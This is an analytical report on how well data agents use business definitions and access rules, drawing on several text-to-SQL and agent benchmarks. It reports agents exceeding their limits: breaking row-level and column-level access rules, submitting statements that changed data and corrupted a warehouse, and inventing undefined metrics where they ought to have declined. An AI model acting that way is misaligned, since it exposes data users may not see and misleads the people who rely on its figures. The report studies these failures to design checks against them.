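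More capable models don't reliably notice when they lack a fact the company left implicit. In *Era by Eon* (2026), a benchmark on such knowledge, the strongest models could compute nearly anything from the data. But two questions depended on recognizing which of several records the company relied on, such as the one proposal whose guaranteed price still applied on the day of signing. Across 72 runs on those two questions, twelve agents produced one correct answer. The four strongest made fewer tool calls on them than on any other question and never abstained. They apparently found a plausible value and stopped.

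*Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?* (Ye, 2026) answers the objection more exactly, and Ye is an independent researcher with no stated product to sell. The study uses DABStep, a benchmark built around a payment company's fee rules. An empty field in a rule means "applies to everything", but a model will usually read it as "unknown". Ye tested four models with tools for looking up definitions, then with the same tools but every definition blanked out. Accuracy on the hard questions was 26 to 36 percentage points higher when the definitions were included. The strongest model scored 37.0% with the schema alone and 77.4% with both the tools and the definitions.

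Ye also turned the definitions into ready-made database views, which produced the right answer on all 176 tasks they covered. Models that had to write their own queries from the same definitions fell short, the weakest by 39 points and the strongest by 5. Better models therefore reduce the need to compute each metric in advance, but somebody still has to write down what the fields mean. Even a 5-point shortfall may be too large for an unattended agent. On questions that combined the definitions with further reasoning, the shortfall was 40 to 54 points, with no clear improvement in stronger models.

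Letting the model look up one rule at a time worked better than pasting the same knowledge into a long prompt. On the strongest model, queries included every required part of the fee rule up to 98% of the time with the lookup, compared with 4% with the long prompt. The model could still ignore the text in both cases. *GROUND* (2026) examines what changes when software also checks the query.

Khoeurn and colleagues found a similar advantage for lookup over a compiler. Across 332 tasks, three models and several database setups, a tool that only reported which table and column each business term referred to beat the compiler in all eight settings, significantly in six. With Gemini 3.1 Pro on one set of databases, the lookup tool scored 83.1% and the compiler 64.8%. Two of the four authors work for the company behind the compiler, so the result goes against their commercial interest. But it is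 mostly evidence about a limited compiler, which could follow only one join at a time and failed on at least one metric in ten. The agents also nearly always wrote the final query themselves, whereas MetricFlow's compiled queries in the dbt test went straight to the database.

### Can a model write the definitions itself?

A model might be able to write down a business's knowledge more cheaply than an analyst. Patel and colleagues tested this on DAB, a benchmark of 54 questions over fragmented company data. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol the records of 12 attempted questions, with feedback on which answers were right, and asked it to write guidance for future attempts. This took under three minutes and cost $1.09. The guidance raised accuracy on the remaining 42 questions by 19 percentage points, or about eight more correct answers.

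The 19-point gain came from better working habits, so it isn't strong evidence for automatic definitions. The guidance, which the paper prints in full, consists of checks such as looking for duplicate rows before counting, measuring how many records a join matches, and looking for ties at the cutoff of a ranking. Patel and colleagues had told the model not to mention dataset names or constants from the examples, so the guidance couldn't define a term like net revenue. The retailer could use such a checklist, but it would still need to define what counts as an order.

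The same experiment included a 162 KB file of knowledge about the databases themselves. The file took nearly an hour to build and slightly lowered accuracy, although the agent spent fewer steps exploring tables. Patel and colleagues suspect that the agent relied on the file too much. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026), which introduced the benchmark, similarly reports that removing the benchmark's descriptions and hints changed accuracy by no more than five points in either direction. In one case, a hint about damaged join keys, which applied to other questions in the dataset, led an agent to abandon a correct answer.

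A more elaborate automated system has matched dbt's best result. *How PyDough Reached 100% Accuracy on dbt's Semantic Layer Benchmark* (Muller-Molina, 2026) reports 220 correct answers out of 220 on the same 11 questions, without the three added tables. The software first profiles every column, counting empty fields and listing common values, and a cheap model writes a description of each column. The software stores this information in a graph along with the relationships between tables. To answer a question, a model writes queries in PyDough, a small language that follows those relationships by name, and a compiler turns them into SQL. The system generates three final candidates and compares their results. Each question takes about 11 model calls and costs 1.5 cents.

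The post, by PyDough's developer, gives dbt's best result as 98.2%, although GPT-5.3 Codex achieved 100%. The developer also ran the queries on a different database engine because dbt's test setup requires an account. The result still seems real, but it isn't evidence that models do well without a semantic layer, because PyDough is a semantic layer with a compiler, though software built most of it. The result also depends on what the questions test. Muller-Molina attributes most of the difficulty to joins, which software can often infer from column names and values, but software can't tell from the orders table whether delivery charges count as revenue.

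In *Living Context Graphs*, Agrawal, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), who work for the vendor Genloop, measured the two kinds of knowledge separately using 499 questions from BIRD. Context their system derived from the data alone raised overall accuracy from 34.1% to 38.7%. On 146 held-out questions that depended on conventions missing from the schema, the same context raised the number of correct answers from 19 to 20.

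The system then learned from 353 other questions with verified answers, which together covered all the conventions needed for the held-out questions. The score on the held-out questions rose from 20 to 53. Showing the model the five most similar past questions with their correct queries, instead of rules learned from them, raised the score only to 35. Checking each proposed rule was essential, since accepting every rule gave a score of 29. A bad rule can do more damage than a bad answer because it affects every later question about the same concept.

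The conventions in that experiment came from answers already known to be correct, and MotherDuck also needed known answers to tune its semantic layer. MotherDuck's *The Surprising Truth About AI-Native Semantic Layers* reports a score of 100% on 445 DABStep questions using a separate semantic layer, which its author had twice argued companies might not need. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote nearly all of the layer from the benchmark's manual, a cheaper Gemini model answered the questions, and Opus revised the text after each round of mistakes until none were left. Because the tuning used the same 445 questions, the score is weak evidence of how the layer would handle new ones. The tuning was also specific to the Gemini model, so replacing the model means repeating the process. The post adds that when Anthropic tried generating metric definitions from raw tables and logs, the text was plausible but preserved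 the ambiguities it was meant to remove.

The retailer could sensibly have a model draft the definitions, find the joins and list the oddities, and have the head of finance approve anything that involves a choice.

### How far to trust the numbers

The studies differ a good deal in who ran them and how many questions they asked.

| Study | Who ran it | Questions | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
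| Ganz and Perigaud, improved tables | Vendor | 11 | 8 to 16 |
| Rumiantsau and Fokeev | Vendor | 99 | 17 to 23 |
| Agrawal and colleagues, held-out questions | Vendor | 146 | 23 |
| Sriram and colleagues | Vendor | 42 | 29 |
| Ye, hard questions | Independent researcher | 332 | 34 to 46 |
| Liao and colleagues, best system | University and Alibaba | 1,066 | 9 to 15 |

The researchers outside the semantic-layer business also found an improvement, so vendor authorship doesn't seem to explain why scores rise, though it may explain how high the final scores are. The last row comes from *EntSQL* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which collected real questions from employees about finance, treasury, personnel and other subjects. Experts wrote the correct queries, along with documents of several pages explaining the business rules. The best system, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, answered 6.8% of the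 questions correctly from the schema alone, 15.9% with the full documents and 21.4% with short extracts containing only the relevant rules.

People who knew the field did much better on a sample of 212 of these questions. They scored 33.5% with the schema, 46.2% with the documents and 84.0% with the extracts, while Claude Code scored 6.1%, 14.6% and 20.3%. The extracts raised the experts' scores much more than the agent's. Part of the reason is that the queries are long, averaging nearly 400 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write text). On the longest queries, no system scored above about 10%, even when given the relevant rule. Newer models would presumably do better than Sonnet 4.6, but these results show that an agent given a definition may still fail to apply it.

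Results are similar on BEAVER, another enterprise benchmark, which draws on real company data warehouses. *NIFT-SQL* (2026) reports that the best agents using GPT-5.2 reach 10.8% accuracy on it. Telling them exactly which tables and columns to use roughly doubles that, but nearly four in five answers are still wrong.

The number of questions matters more than the number of runs. Running a question 20 times shows whether a system answers it consistently, but not how the system would do on questions that weren't tested. If a system always gets the same one in ten of all possible insurance questions wrong, it still has about a 31% chance of answering 11 randomly chosen questions correctly (0.9 multiplied by itself 11 times). Running each of those questions 20 times would then produce a perfect 220 out of 220. Neither dbt's 100% nor PyDough's can rule out a one-in-ten error rate, even without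 considering that dbt's added tables were made for the test.

An agent that acts also needs several answers in a row to be right. The retailer's agent ran three queries before it paused the campaign on 3 November. If each had a 68.7% chance of being right, and mistakes were independent, all three would be right about a third of the time. At 98.2% each, all three would be right about 95% of the time. Neither figure is a forecast for the retailer, because the November queries were easier than most benchmark questions and mistakes often share a cause, such as a misunderstood column. But an accuracy that is useful to an analyst, who can discard a bad answer, may be far too low for an agent that acts on the results of several queries.

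None of these comparisons scored an action. *Argo-Bench* (2026) has agents ban fraudulent accounts, allocate courier budgets or issue back pay in a simulated company with 235 tables, and grades each decision by its consequences in the simulation. The best of 14 models scored 95 or more out of 100 on only 34.8% of the 210 tasks. But those figures don't compare agents with and without a semantic layer, so the retailer can't use them to estimate how many wrong pauses its definitions would prevent. It could get a better estimate by disconnecting the agent's pause tool and running the agent on past days for which an analyst has worked out what happened, once with the definitions and once without them for each day.

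## Giving an agent definitions versus enforcing them

Suppose the retailer's agent has the definition of net revenue in its prompt, including the filter that removes test orders, but writes a query without that filter. The query still runs, and the agent acts on a figure that is too high. This can happen because the retailer only supplied the definition, and nothing ensured that the query followed it. To enforce a definition, ordinary software applies or checks it, so a query that breaks it doesn't run.

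Software can enforce a definition at several points. A compiler such as MetricFlow writes the query itself and always includes the filter. A validator reads a query the model has written and rejects it if the filter is missing. The database can also enforce some rules, especially row-level security, which determines which rows of a table a given user or agent may see. If the retailer's French team may see only French orders, the warehouse can exclude all other rows before it runs any query for that team.

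### How GROUND checks a query

*GROUND*, by Aravind Sasidharan Pillai, a data architect at the car-industry company Cox Automotive, tests a validator of the same name. It uses invented car-dealer data, with 10 approved metrics and four users with access to different dealers' data. The model receives the definitions, the approved joins and the row-level rule for the person asking. It then writes a query, and software runs seven checks on the query.

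| Check | The query fails if it |
|---|---|
| Schema | Names a table or column that doesn't exist |
| Metric | Changes the approved formula or names an undefined metric |
| Join | Connects tables by a path that nobody has approved |
| Grain | Counts the lines of a repair order as separate orders |
| Filter | Leaves out a filter that the metric requires |
| Security | Omits or widens the user's row-level rule |
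| Cost | Reads a large table without the date limit that the question implies |

In one test, the manager of the West region asked for last month's service revenue. The approved formula adds up what customers paid for labour and parts. Given only the table structure, Claude Opus 4.8 used the right formula and month but left out the conditions limiting the total to closed orders, retail customers, posted lines, active dealers and the West region. The manager would have received a total that included the wrong kinds of work and covered the whole country. GROUND's query had all five conditions.

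When a query fails a check, the software returns the reason to the model, which must either decline or revise the query, up to three times. If the model declines from the start, it must choose one of four types of refusal: ask for clarification, reject an undefined metric, reject an unknown table or metric, or reject an unsupported dimension. For example, a request for customer lifetime value by dealer is rejected as an undefined metric because nobody has approved a formula for it.

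Typed refusals are especially useful when nobody is reading the replies, since other software can act on the type. The retailer could send every "undefined metric" refusal to the head of finance. A request for clarification is harder to handle overnight, when nobody is available to answer it, so the agent should end its investigation without pausing anything.

### What the tests found

Pillai gave 100 questions to four systems that all ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Of the questions, 82 needed a query and 18 called for a refusal.

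| System | What the model received | Broke row-level security | Correct values | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Table structure | 78% | 0% | 2,140 |
| Schema retrieval | Descriptions of tables that matched the question | 53% | 0% | 1,574 |
| Definitions only | Approved metrics and dimensions | 35% | 50.0% | 6,102 |
| GROUND | Definitions, joins, the row-level rule and the checks | 0% | 95.1% | 10,714 |

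GROUND used five times as many tokens as the direct system and took 7.8 seconds per question instead of 6.1. Most of the extra tokens are the definitions, which go into every prompt, so the cost would be lower with a provider that charges less for repeated text. The checks added little. The definitions and checks made little difference to refusals. GROUND chose the right type of refusal for 17 of the 18 questions, and the direct system did so for 16.

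The reference answers for most of these questions came from the same semantic layer that GROUND uses, which could favour it. Pillai therefore repeated the test on 271,718 real complaints from the US road-safety regulator, with 40 questions and hand-written reference queries. In this test, an analyst at a carmaker was allowed to see only complaints about that company's vehicles. The direct and definitions-only systems each broke this rule on 33% of questions, the schema-retrieval system on 25%, and GROUND on none.

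A harder set of 40 questions on the same data included 16 about plausible-sounding metrics that nobody had defined, such as "injury rate". Pillai tested four models on this set, running GROUND three times with each. The figures without GROUND are averages of the direct and schema-retrieval systems.

| Model | Broke row-level security, without → with GROUND | Invented or altered a metric | Correct values |
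|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11% → 0% | 55% → 7.5% | 50% → 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11% → 0% | 59% → 4% | 71% → 91% |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.5% → 0% | 48% → 1% | 61% → 60% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13% → 0% | 70% → 4% | 32% → 25% |

Pillai says governance makes a weak model "safe, not smart". GROUND never broke a row-level rule or missed a required filter, even with Llama, a much weaker model, but it didn't make Llama or GPT-5.2 more accurate on these questions.

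The validator also didn't stop the strongest model, Opus 4.8, from inventing a metric. When asked about year-over-year change, the model wrote its own growth formula in all three runs when it should have declined. The semantic layer had no approved formula for that metric and didn't list it as undefined, so the validator had nothing to compare the query with. Software can easily detect a missing filter because someone has written down the filter that should be there, but recognising that a request falls outside everything the company has defined takes judgement, which GROUND leaves to the model.

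### What the comparison leaves out

The three other systems received the user's identity but not the row-level rule that set which dealers the user was allowed to see. The 35% result shows, unsurprisingly, that a model can't work out access rules from metric definitions. It doesn't measure how often a model would break a rule it had been given.

Another problem with the 78% is that GROUND's security check also fails any query that omits the filter for active dealers, even when the user is allowed to see every dealer. The failure rate for required filters is also 78% in the direct system, and both rates are 53% in schema retrieval, so the two measures may largely be counting the same omission. The 33% on the vehicle data is a better estimate of how often a model that hasn't been given the rule shows someone the wrong rows.

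The validator also uses the same checks that score the results. Any query that passes validation will pass scoring too, so a result of zero violations is nearly guaranteed, and any violation the checks miss goes undetected in both. For example, a check for the West region's condition might pass a query where the condition appears only in a part that doesn't affect the final total. Pillai acknowledges the overlap and asks for an independent evaluator. The accuracy scores don't have this weakness because they compare values with reference answers, although some of GROUND's lead there also comes from having access to the rule.

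*GROUND* gives indirect evidence about the missing condition, in which a model has the rule but no validator. Of the 82 queries, 73 passed every check on the first attempt and 9 needed revision. Without the validator, the model would therefore have broken the rule in at most 9 of the 82 queries, or 11%. The real number is probably lower, because some of the nine revisions may have been for other reasons.

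### Models that know the rule

*Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (Fei et al., 2026) put each user's access rules in the prompt and counted how often models broke them or answered a question they should have refused. With column-level rules, GPT-5 failed on 2.6% of questions in the easiest benchmark and 17.8% in the hardest. The paper also tested row-level rules, but only on 298 cases.

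| Model | Broke the row-level rule | Refused a permitted question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.8% | 9.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 26.0% | 5.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, coder version | 50.3% | 0.9% |

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably do better. Still, the pattern suggests that most of GROUND's 35-point advantage over definitions alone came from telling the model the rule, and the last few points from enforcing it.

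A failure rate of a few percent is too high for an access rule. If the retailer's agent runs 1,000 queries a day under a row-level rule and breaks the rule in 2% of them, it reads forbidden rows 20 times a day. Hiding the forbidden columns from the model isn't a reliable substitute for a check either. When Fei and colleagues did this with GPT-5 mini, its failure rate on one benchmark rose from 12.7% to 26.8%. The model more often guessed the names of hidden columns, and more often answered from the visible columns when it should have refused.

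*Policy-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Column-Level Access Control in Text-to-SQL* (Miyamoto, Xin and Yamana, 2026) tests subtler rules, such as allowing a salary column inside an average but never on its own. With the rules in its prompt, Claude Opus 4.5 broke them on 20.4% of questions in one benchmark and 17.8% in another. A checker that listed the violations and allowed up to three retries reduced these rates to 0.5% and 5.0%. The remaining violations were queries that still broke a rule after the last retry, so the software must withhold any query that is still failing at that point.

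The same study also enforced the rules while the model was writing, using software that removed forbidden column names from the model's options wherever a column name could come next. This brought violations to zero on all three open models tested. This method requires access to the model's internals, so the retailer couldn't use it with a model it rents through an ordinary commercial interface. It also doesn't ensure that permitted queries are correct, and the largest of the three models returned the correct result on only 48% of the allowed questions in the first benchmark.

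However, in Ye's experiment with payment data, the agents without declared rules submitted 166 statements that would have changed the data, and they corrupted the warehouse twice. The agents given a list of forbidden operations submitted no such statements in about 3,200 runs, so the validator that enforced the list never had to reject anything.

The difference probably comes from how often each rule conflicts with the user's request. An agent almost never has to delete rows to answer a question about fees, so it can obey a ban on deleting and still answer. A row-level rule often forbids exactly what the user has asked for, such as a national total for a regional manager, so the agent has to choose between following the rule and fulfilling the request.

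*GROUND* supports a narrower practical lesson than its headline numbers suggest. A company has to write its access rules separately from its metric definitions, give them to the model so that most queries are right the first time, and use software to block the rest. The warehouse is the best place to enforce row-level security because it can apply the rule to every query, including those that bypass a validator.

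This creates a new risk for an agent, because a database may remove rows without any notice. Suppose the retailer sells £60,000 a day in Britain and £40,000 in France, and an administrator mistakenly limits the agent to British orders. The agent's next query for total revenue returns £60,000 with no error, which looks like a 40% drop. The query tool should therefore return the scope with the figure, as in "£60,000, British orders only", and block comparisons between figures with different scopes.

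### The case for trusting an agent with a semantic layer

Vendors often suggest that a semantic layer makes an agent trustworthy. Stated in full, the argument needs five premises:

1. Every figure the agent uses comes through the semantic layer.
2. The definitions in the layer are right.
3. The definitions are current.
4. The agent picks the right definition for the task.
5. A right figure leads to a right action.

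If all five were true, the conclusion would follow. Enforcement helps with some of them, but each can fail while the other four hold.

An agent can usually get figures from outside the semantic layer. The retailer's agent might check a campaign's results on the advertising platform, which might count a sale up to seven days after a click, while the retailer's definition counts only orders placed during the visit. A campaign could then have 40 conversions on the platform and 5 in the semantic layer. Coginiti's *Authorized Isn't Correct* (2026), from a semantic-layer vendor, concedes that the protection covers only the questions the layer models, and that an agent writing its own queries on raw tables again chooses its own joins. *Making Your Data Ready for Agentic AI* recommends that agents never reach the underlying tables directly. Even without access to those tables, an agent can still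 receive figures in a platform's report, a spreadsheet or a message. The model can also divide one governed figure by another and produce a metric that nobody has defined, which is roughly what Opus 4.8 did with year-over-year change.

A definition can be wrong even when every query follows it. Suppose the retailer's conversion rate counts all visits, including those by automated programs that collect prices. One night a new program makes 5,000 visits and buys nothing. The rate falls, and the agent wrongly attributes the drop to the newest campaign.

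A gap in the definitions can be just as damaging. In an early version of GROUND, a query for fourth-quarter gross profit passed all the governance checks but returned nothing, because it filtered for "Q4 2025" in a column that stores "2025-Q4". A person would have suspected a mistake, but an agent might have read the empty result as a quarter without profit. Pillai fixed the problem by adding a rule about dates to the semantic layer.

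### Definitions that are out of date or in conflict

A definition can go out of date when the company changes it but an old copy remains somewhere, or when the business changes and nobody updates the definition.

Old copies are common because the same definition often exists in several places. The retailer's formula for net revenue may be in the compiler, the agent's prompt, a tool description, and a correction the agent saved months ago. If the head of finance edits only the compiler's version, the agent computes revenue one way and describes it another. *REGAL* (2026), a design for agents that read operational data from computer systems, avoids part of this problem by generating the agent's tools from the same registry that holds the metric definitions, so one edit changes both.

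A change in the business is harder to notice. Suppose the retailer's website starts marking some abandoned orders as "void". The definition of net revenue excludes only orders with the status "cancelled", so the void orders count as sales. The definition's text and version number stay the same, so no check fails. The retailer can catch this by comparing the metric with a figure from outside the layer, such as the payment provider's daily total. If the gap is unusually large, it can stop any action that depends on the metric.

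Patel and colleagues call the general problem semantic consistency. They point out that a database can track which tables a formula uses, but notes in plain language depend on one another in ways that nobody has recorded. A note that says "conversion below 2% means that the checkout is broken" becomes false when the company redefines a visit, although the note never mentions visits. They describe three policies for keeping such knowledge up to date, which they borrow from database design:

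| Policy | How it works | Where the retailer could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Every agent has the latest approved version before it runs | Metrics that can trigger an action |
| Eventual | Updates spread over time, and agents may briefly disagree | Background notes that help an analyst |
| Query-triggered | The system rechecks an entry when an agent needs it | A large store of rarely used notes |

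The last column is a suggestion for the retailer. Patel and colleagues treat the choice among these policies as an open research question. Applying the strong policy to thousands of notes would take a lot of resources, but the retailer has only a handful of metrics that can trigger a campaign pause or a discount change.

Definitions can also conflict when all of them are up to date. The finance team may exclude sales tax from revenue while the marketing team includes it, and both may have good reasons. Patel and colleagues propose giving each definition a scope, such as one user, one team or the whole company, so that different versions can coexist. This works when a team asks a question, because the agent can use that team's definition, but it doesn't settle which version the agent should use when it acts for the whole company. *Making Your Data Ready for Agentic AI* calls conflicting definitions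 a company's biggest agent risk and recommends one agreed definition for each metric. If the retailer can't get agreement, each rule that triggers an action should at least specify the exact definition it uses. If the agent finds two possible definitions and the rule specifies neither, the agent shouldn't act.

Thoughtworks recommends that every metric also have a temporal rule, which states when its definition applies. This matters most for standing rules, because a person approved each one with a particular definition in mind.

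Suppose the manager has allowed the agent to pause the newest campaign whenever conversion falls below 2.5%. The head of finance then decides that an order counts only once its payment clears. A fifth of orders haven't cleared by 11 a.m., so a normal morning of 20,000 visits now yields 480 counted orders instead of 600, and the conversion rate drops from 3.0% to 2.4%. The agent, still following the manager's rule, starts pausing campaigns every day.

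A change can also make a rule too weak. If the company stops counting 2,000 automated visits, the normal rate rises to 3.3%. Orders must then fall below 450, instead of 500, to trigger the rule. Nobody is likely to notice, because the only symptom is that the agent does nothing.

*Making Your Data Ready for Agentic AI* presents it as an advantage that a company can change a definition in one place and have the change take effect everywhere. That is right for dashboards. For standing rules it means that an edit by the finance team can change what the agent does to advertising, without the person who approved the rule knowing about it. The retailer could prevent this with a fixed procedure:

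1. Each standing rule records the version of every metric it uses.
2. When someone publishes a new version, software suspends the rules that depend on it, including those that use it through another metric. The agent can still investigate and report.
3. Software replays each suspended rule on past days under both versions and lists the days on which the decision would have been different.
4. The person who approved the rule looks at that list and approves the rule again, changes its threshold or withdraws it.
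5. Just before acting, the agent's software checks that the version is still the one in the rule, in case it changed during the investigation.

Suspending a rule can be riskier than leaving it on. If the rule stops a campaign that is spending far more than its budget, switching it off could be expensive. Such a rule should keep using the old version of the metric until its owner decides, which is possible only if the retailer can still compute the metric that way. Approving rules again also takes people's time, so the software should suspend only the rules whose results could change. If the head of finance corrects a spelling mistake in a description, for example, nobody should have to approve 30 rules again.

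### Picking the right definition and acting on it

An agent can use the wrong metric even when a company enforces its definitions perfectly. Suppose the retailer sells 100 coats a week at £100 each, and each coat costs it £70. The agent tries a 20% discount, and sales rise to 140 coats a week. When asked whether the discount worked, the agent looks up net revenue, finds that it has risen from £10,000 to £11,200, and keeps the discount. But gross margin has fallen from £3,000 to £1,400. No check fails, because net revenue is an approved metric and the figure is exact.

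Even very strict enforcement leaves this choice to the model. *Bounded Semantic Planning and Deterministic Compilation for Reliable Enterprise Text-to-SQL* (Ai, 2026) describes a system in which the model can't name a table, a column or a join. The model chooses from a list of approved options that software prepares for the question, and a compiler turns the choice into a query. The options are detailed enough to distinguish the customer who holds an insurance policy from the agent who sold it, although the database stores both in the same table.

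On a comparison set of 38 questions about an invented insurer, this system answered 37 correctly in all three runs, compared with 21 for a model that wrote its own queries. It refused once in 114 runs and never returned a wrong answer. Ai developed the compiler while looking at the benchmark, and the other model didn't receive the definitions, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of enforcement alone. Ai also states that the design doesn't prove business correctness, because the model may pick the wrong option from the approved list.

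The retailer can make some of these choices itself. A rule could require the agent to use gross margin to decide whether a discount continues, which would have ended this one after a week. That works for decisions the company can anticipate. For the rest, the agent has to work out what the business cares about, which isn't in a list of formulas.

Finally, an exact figure from the right definition can still lead to a bad action. One reason is that the agent may make an unsupported claim about a cause. Pillai's list of errors includes such claims, but none of GROUND's seven checks covers them. The action can also be wrong when the agent has the cause right. Suppose a campaign is lowering the conversion rate, and the agent pauses it. The retailer is running that campaign with a coat manufacturer and has promised to keep it on the air until the end of November, with a £10,000 penalty for stopping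 early. The contract is a PDF in the legal department's folder, and the semantic layer has no metric for it.

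## Finding out why a number changed

When the retailer's agent paused the campaign on 3 November, it relied on three claims: the conversion rate had fallen by more than chance would explain, the new campaign's visits accounted for the fall, and the campaign had caused it. Each claim needs its own evidence. *Open Tabular Insight Extraction* (2026), a review of systems that look for insights in tables, similarly distinguishes descriptive, inferential and causal insights, and finds that current systems mostly produce descriptive ones.

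Chance is easy to rule out for that morning, though most alerts are much less clear. At the usual 3.0% conversion rate, 25,000 visits bring about 750 orders. If visitors decide independently, the total will nearly always be between about 695 and 805, but the retailer had 605.

### False alarms

Suppose the agent checks 50 metrics every five minutes, and each check has a 0.1% chance of raising an alarm when nothing has happened. That makes 14,400 checks and about 14 false alarms a day. If the retailer has two real problems a week, roughly 100 of its 102 weekly alarms are false, and an agent that acted on all of them would be responding to noise 98% of the time.

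The usual remedies all give something up:

| Change to the monitoring | False alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Check once an hour | About one a day | The agent may notice a problem an hour late |
| Cut the false-alarm rate to 0.001% | About one a week | The agent misses smaller real changes |
| Require two alarms in a row | One in 70 days, if the checks were independent | Five minutes' delay |

The 70-day figure is optimistic. Neighbouring checks often include the same unusual quarter of an hour, so one fluke can easily trigger two alarms in a row. The retailer can also set a minimum size, so that the agent ignores any change worth less than, say, £200 a day.

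The agent's choice of baseline also matters. A fixed threshold for orders per hour would trigger an alert every night when orders drop. *Adtributor* (Bhagwan, Kumar and colleagues, 2014) describes a Microsoft advertising system that compares each figure with a forecast based on eight weeks of history, allowing for time of day and day of the week. Staff set the permitted deviation by hand, from experience.

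Some signals go off so often that an alarm means almost nothing. *Fault-Free Profiles and Decision-Level Training for Root Cause Analysis* (2026) examined ten days of data from a bank's software, with 136 deliberately injected faults. Two components registered as abnormally slow in 97–98% of the fault-free periods but were the root cause in only 7–14% of the incidents. The paper recommends giving the model the rate at which each signal goes off when nothing is wrong. The retailer could do this with little effort by running its alert rules over a few quiet weeks and attaching the resulting rate to each alarm.

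An investigation can also produce false alarms. If the agent compares 20 segments and flags any difference that chance would produce 5% of the time, it has a 64% chance of flagging at least one segment even when all the differences are due to chance. The software should count the splits the agent has tried and require stronger evidence as the number grows. Testing the suspected segment on data the agent hasn't seen yet, such as the next day's, also guards against false alarms.

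### Which segments account for the change

An overall rate is an average of the segments' rates, weighted by each segment's share of visits. It can therefore move because the shares change or because the rates do:

```
change in overall rate
  = sum over segments of (new share - old share) x old rate    (mix effect)
  + sum over segments of new share x (new rate - old rate)     (rate effect)
```

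Here are two weeks at the retailer:

| | Week 1 visits | Week 1 rate | Week 2 visits | Week 2 rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile | 1,000 | 2.0% | 3,000 | 2.2% |
| Desktop | 1,000 | 6.0% | 1,000 | 6.2% |
| All | 2,000 | 4.0% | 4,000 | 3.2% |

Mobile's share of visits rose from 50% to 75%, and desktop's fell from 50% to 25%. The mix effect is 0.25 × 2.0 − 0.25 × 6.0, or −1.0 point. The rate effect is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.2, or +0.2 points. The two effects add up to the fall of 0.8 points. Both segments improved, and orders rose from 80 to 128.

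Suppose the agent is allowed to offer 10% off whenever conversion drops below 3.5%. In week 2 it would cut the price for customers who were already buying, and in greater numbers than before. At £50 an order, a 10% discount on 128 orders would give away £640 a week when there was no problem to fix. If the surge in mobile visits ends the following week, conversion will go back to about 4%, and the agent may attribute the rise to the discount.

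The retailer could still have a problem with its advertising. If the 2,000 extra mobile visits came from ads at 40p a click, they cost £800 and brought 46 extra mobile orders, or about £17 per extra order. If the retailer earns less than that on an average order, it should look at its advertising rather than its prices.

The +0.2 also deserves little weight because there were so few orders. Desktop went from 60 orders per thousand visits to 62, which could easily be due to chance. Even the overall fall from 4.0% to 3.2% would turn up by chance about one time in nine. The jump in mobile visits is the only change in the table that is clearly not due to chance.

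The formula is also not the only way to divide up the change. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the "Why"*, use Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing out a joint result. Applied here, the method would switch mobile visits, mobile orders and desktop orders from their old values to their new ones, one at a time, in every possible order. Each number's contribution is the average effect of switching it. The two methods assign the blame differently:

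| Method | Mobile | Desktop | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix and rate effects, added up for each segment | +0.65 | −1.45 | −0.80 |
| Shapley values for visits and orders | −0.875 | +0.075 | −0.80 |

The mix-and-rate method attributes the change to desktop, because desktop converts best and lost half its share, while the Shapley method attributes it to mobile, because mobile visits grew so much. Both methods are exact, and their segment contributions sum to the total change. An agent told to find "the segment responsible" will name desktop or mobile depending on which method its software uses, so the retailer should choose a method in advance and treat the result as accounting.

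Simpson's paradox occurs when a trend in the total reverses in its parts. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (2025), which tests language models on statistical pitfalls, gives the example of a drug that looks beneficial overall but harms patients in every age group. A model gets full credit only if it identifies age as the confounder and explains that the overall figure is misleading.

Splitting the data further can also mislead. The same benchmark covers Berkson's paradox, in which selecting a subgroup creates a false correlation. Suppose customers contact support either because a parcel is late or because an item is faulty. Among the customers who contact support, late parcels will contain faulty items less often than on-time ones, even if lateness and faults are unrelated among all customers.

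### Adtributor and contribution analysis

When a number can be split by dozens of dimensions, an agent needs a way to choose which split best explains a change. Bhagwan and colleagues built Adtributor, which scores a set of segments by explanatory power (how much of the change they cover), succinctness (how few there are) and surprise (how far their shares differ from the forecast).

In the Adtributor example, revenue was forecast at $100 but came to $50. One data centre's revenue fell from $94 to $47, which accounts for 94% of the drop. But that data centre handles 94% of revenue on any day, so any general decline will show up there. By device, revenue fell from $25 to $1 on phones, from $25 to nothing on tablets, and by only $1 on PCs. Phones and tablets account for 98% of the drop, and their shares of revenue changed drastically. Adtributor chooses device over data centre because of this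 change in shares, which is called surprise.

Adtributor located changes with over 95% accuracy on 128 alerts from two weeks of real data, but Bhagwan and colleagues call this only the first step. In one case, the tool narrowed a drop in ads per search to a few search terms, including "pope". An administrator then had to work out that a papal election was under way and that advertisers don't bid on such searches. In another case, the tool pointed to a browser, and the cause turned out to be a mistake in a configuration file, which, unlike the election, the company could do something about.

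*RiskLoc* (2022) points out that the original tool looks for causes within one dimension at a time. The tool's developers thought this was enough because causes spanning several dimensions were very rare in about a year of alerts. Later methods search combinations such as "phones in France". *Generic and Robust Root Cause Localization for Multi-Dimensional Data* (2023) adds a check for causes outside all the recorded dimensions, which is useful for an agent that would otherwise always name some segment as the cause.

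Commercial products offer the same kind of analysis. Google Cloud's *Contribution analysis overview* describes contribution analysis, also called "key driver analysis", and Google's *bigquery-analyze-contribution* documents a tool that lets an agent run the analysis and get the top contributors.

The word "driver" suggests a cause. GoodData's *Key Driver Analysis*, documentation from an analytics vendor, sensibly tells users to confirm the cause with root cause analysis. But GoodData's *Key Driver Analysis Skill*, which describes the same feature for an AI assistant, lists "What caused the sales drop this month?" as a question that a ranking of segments answers. An agent that uses the ranking to set a discount is acting on a cause that has not been confirmed.

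### Checking the measurement first

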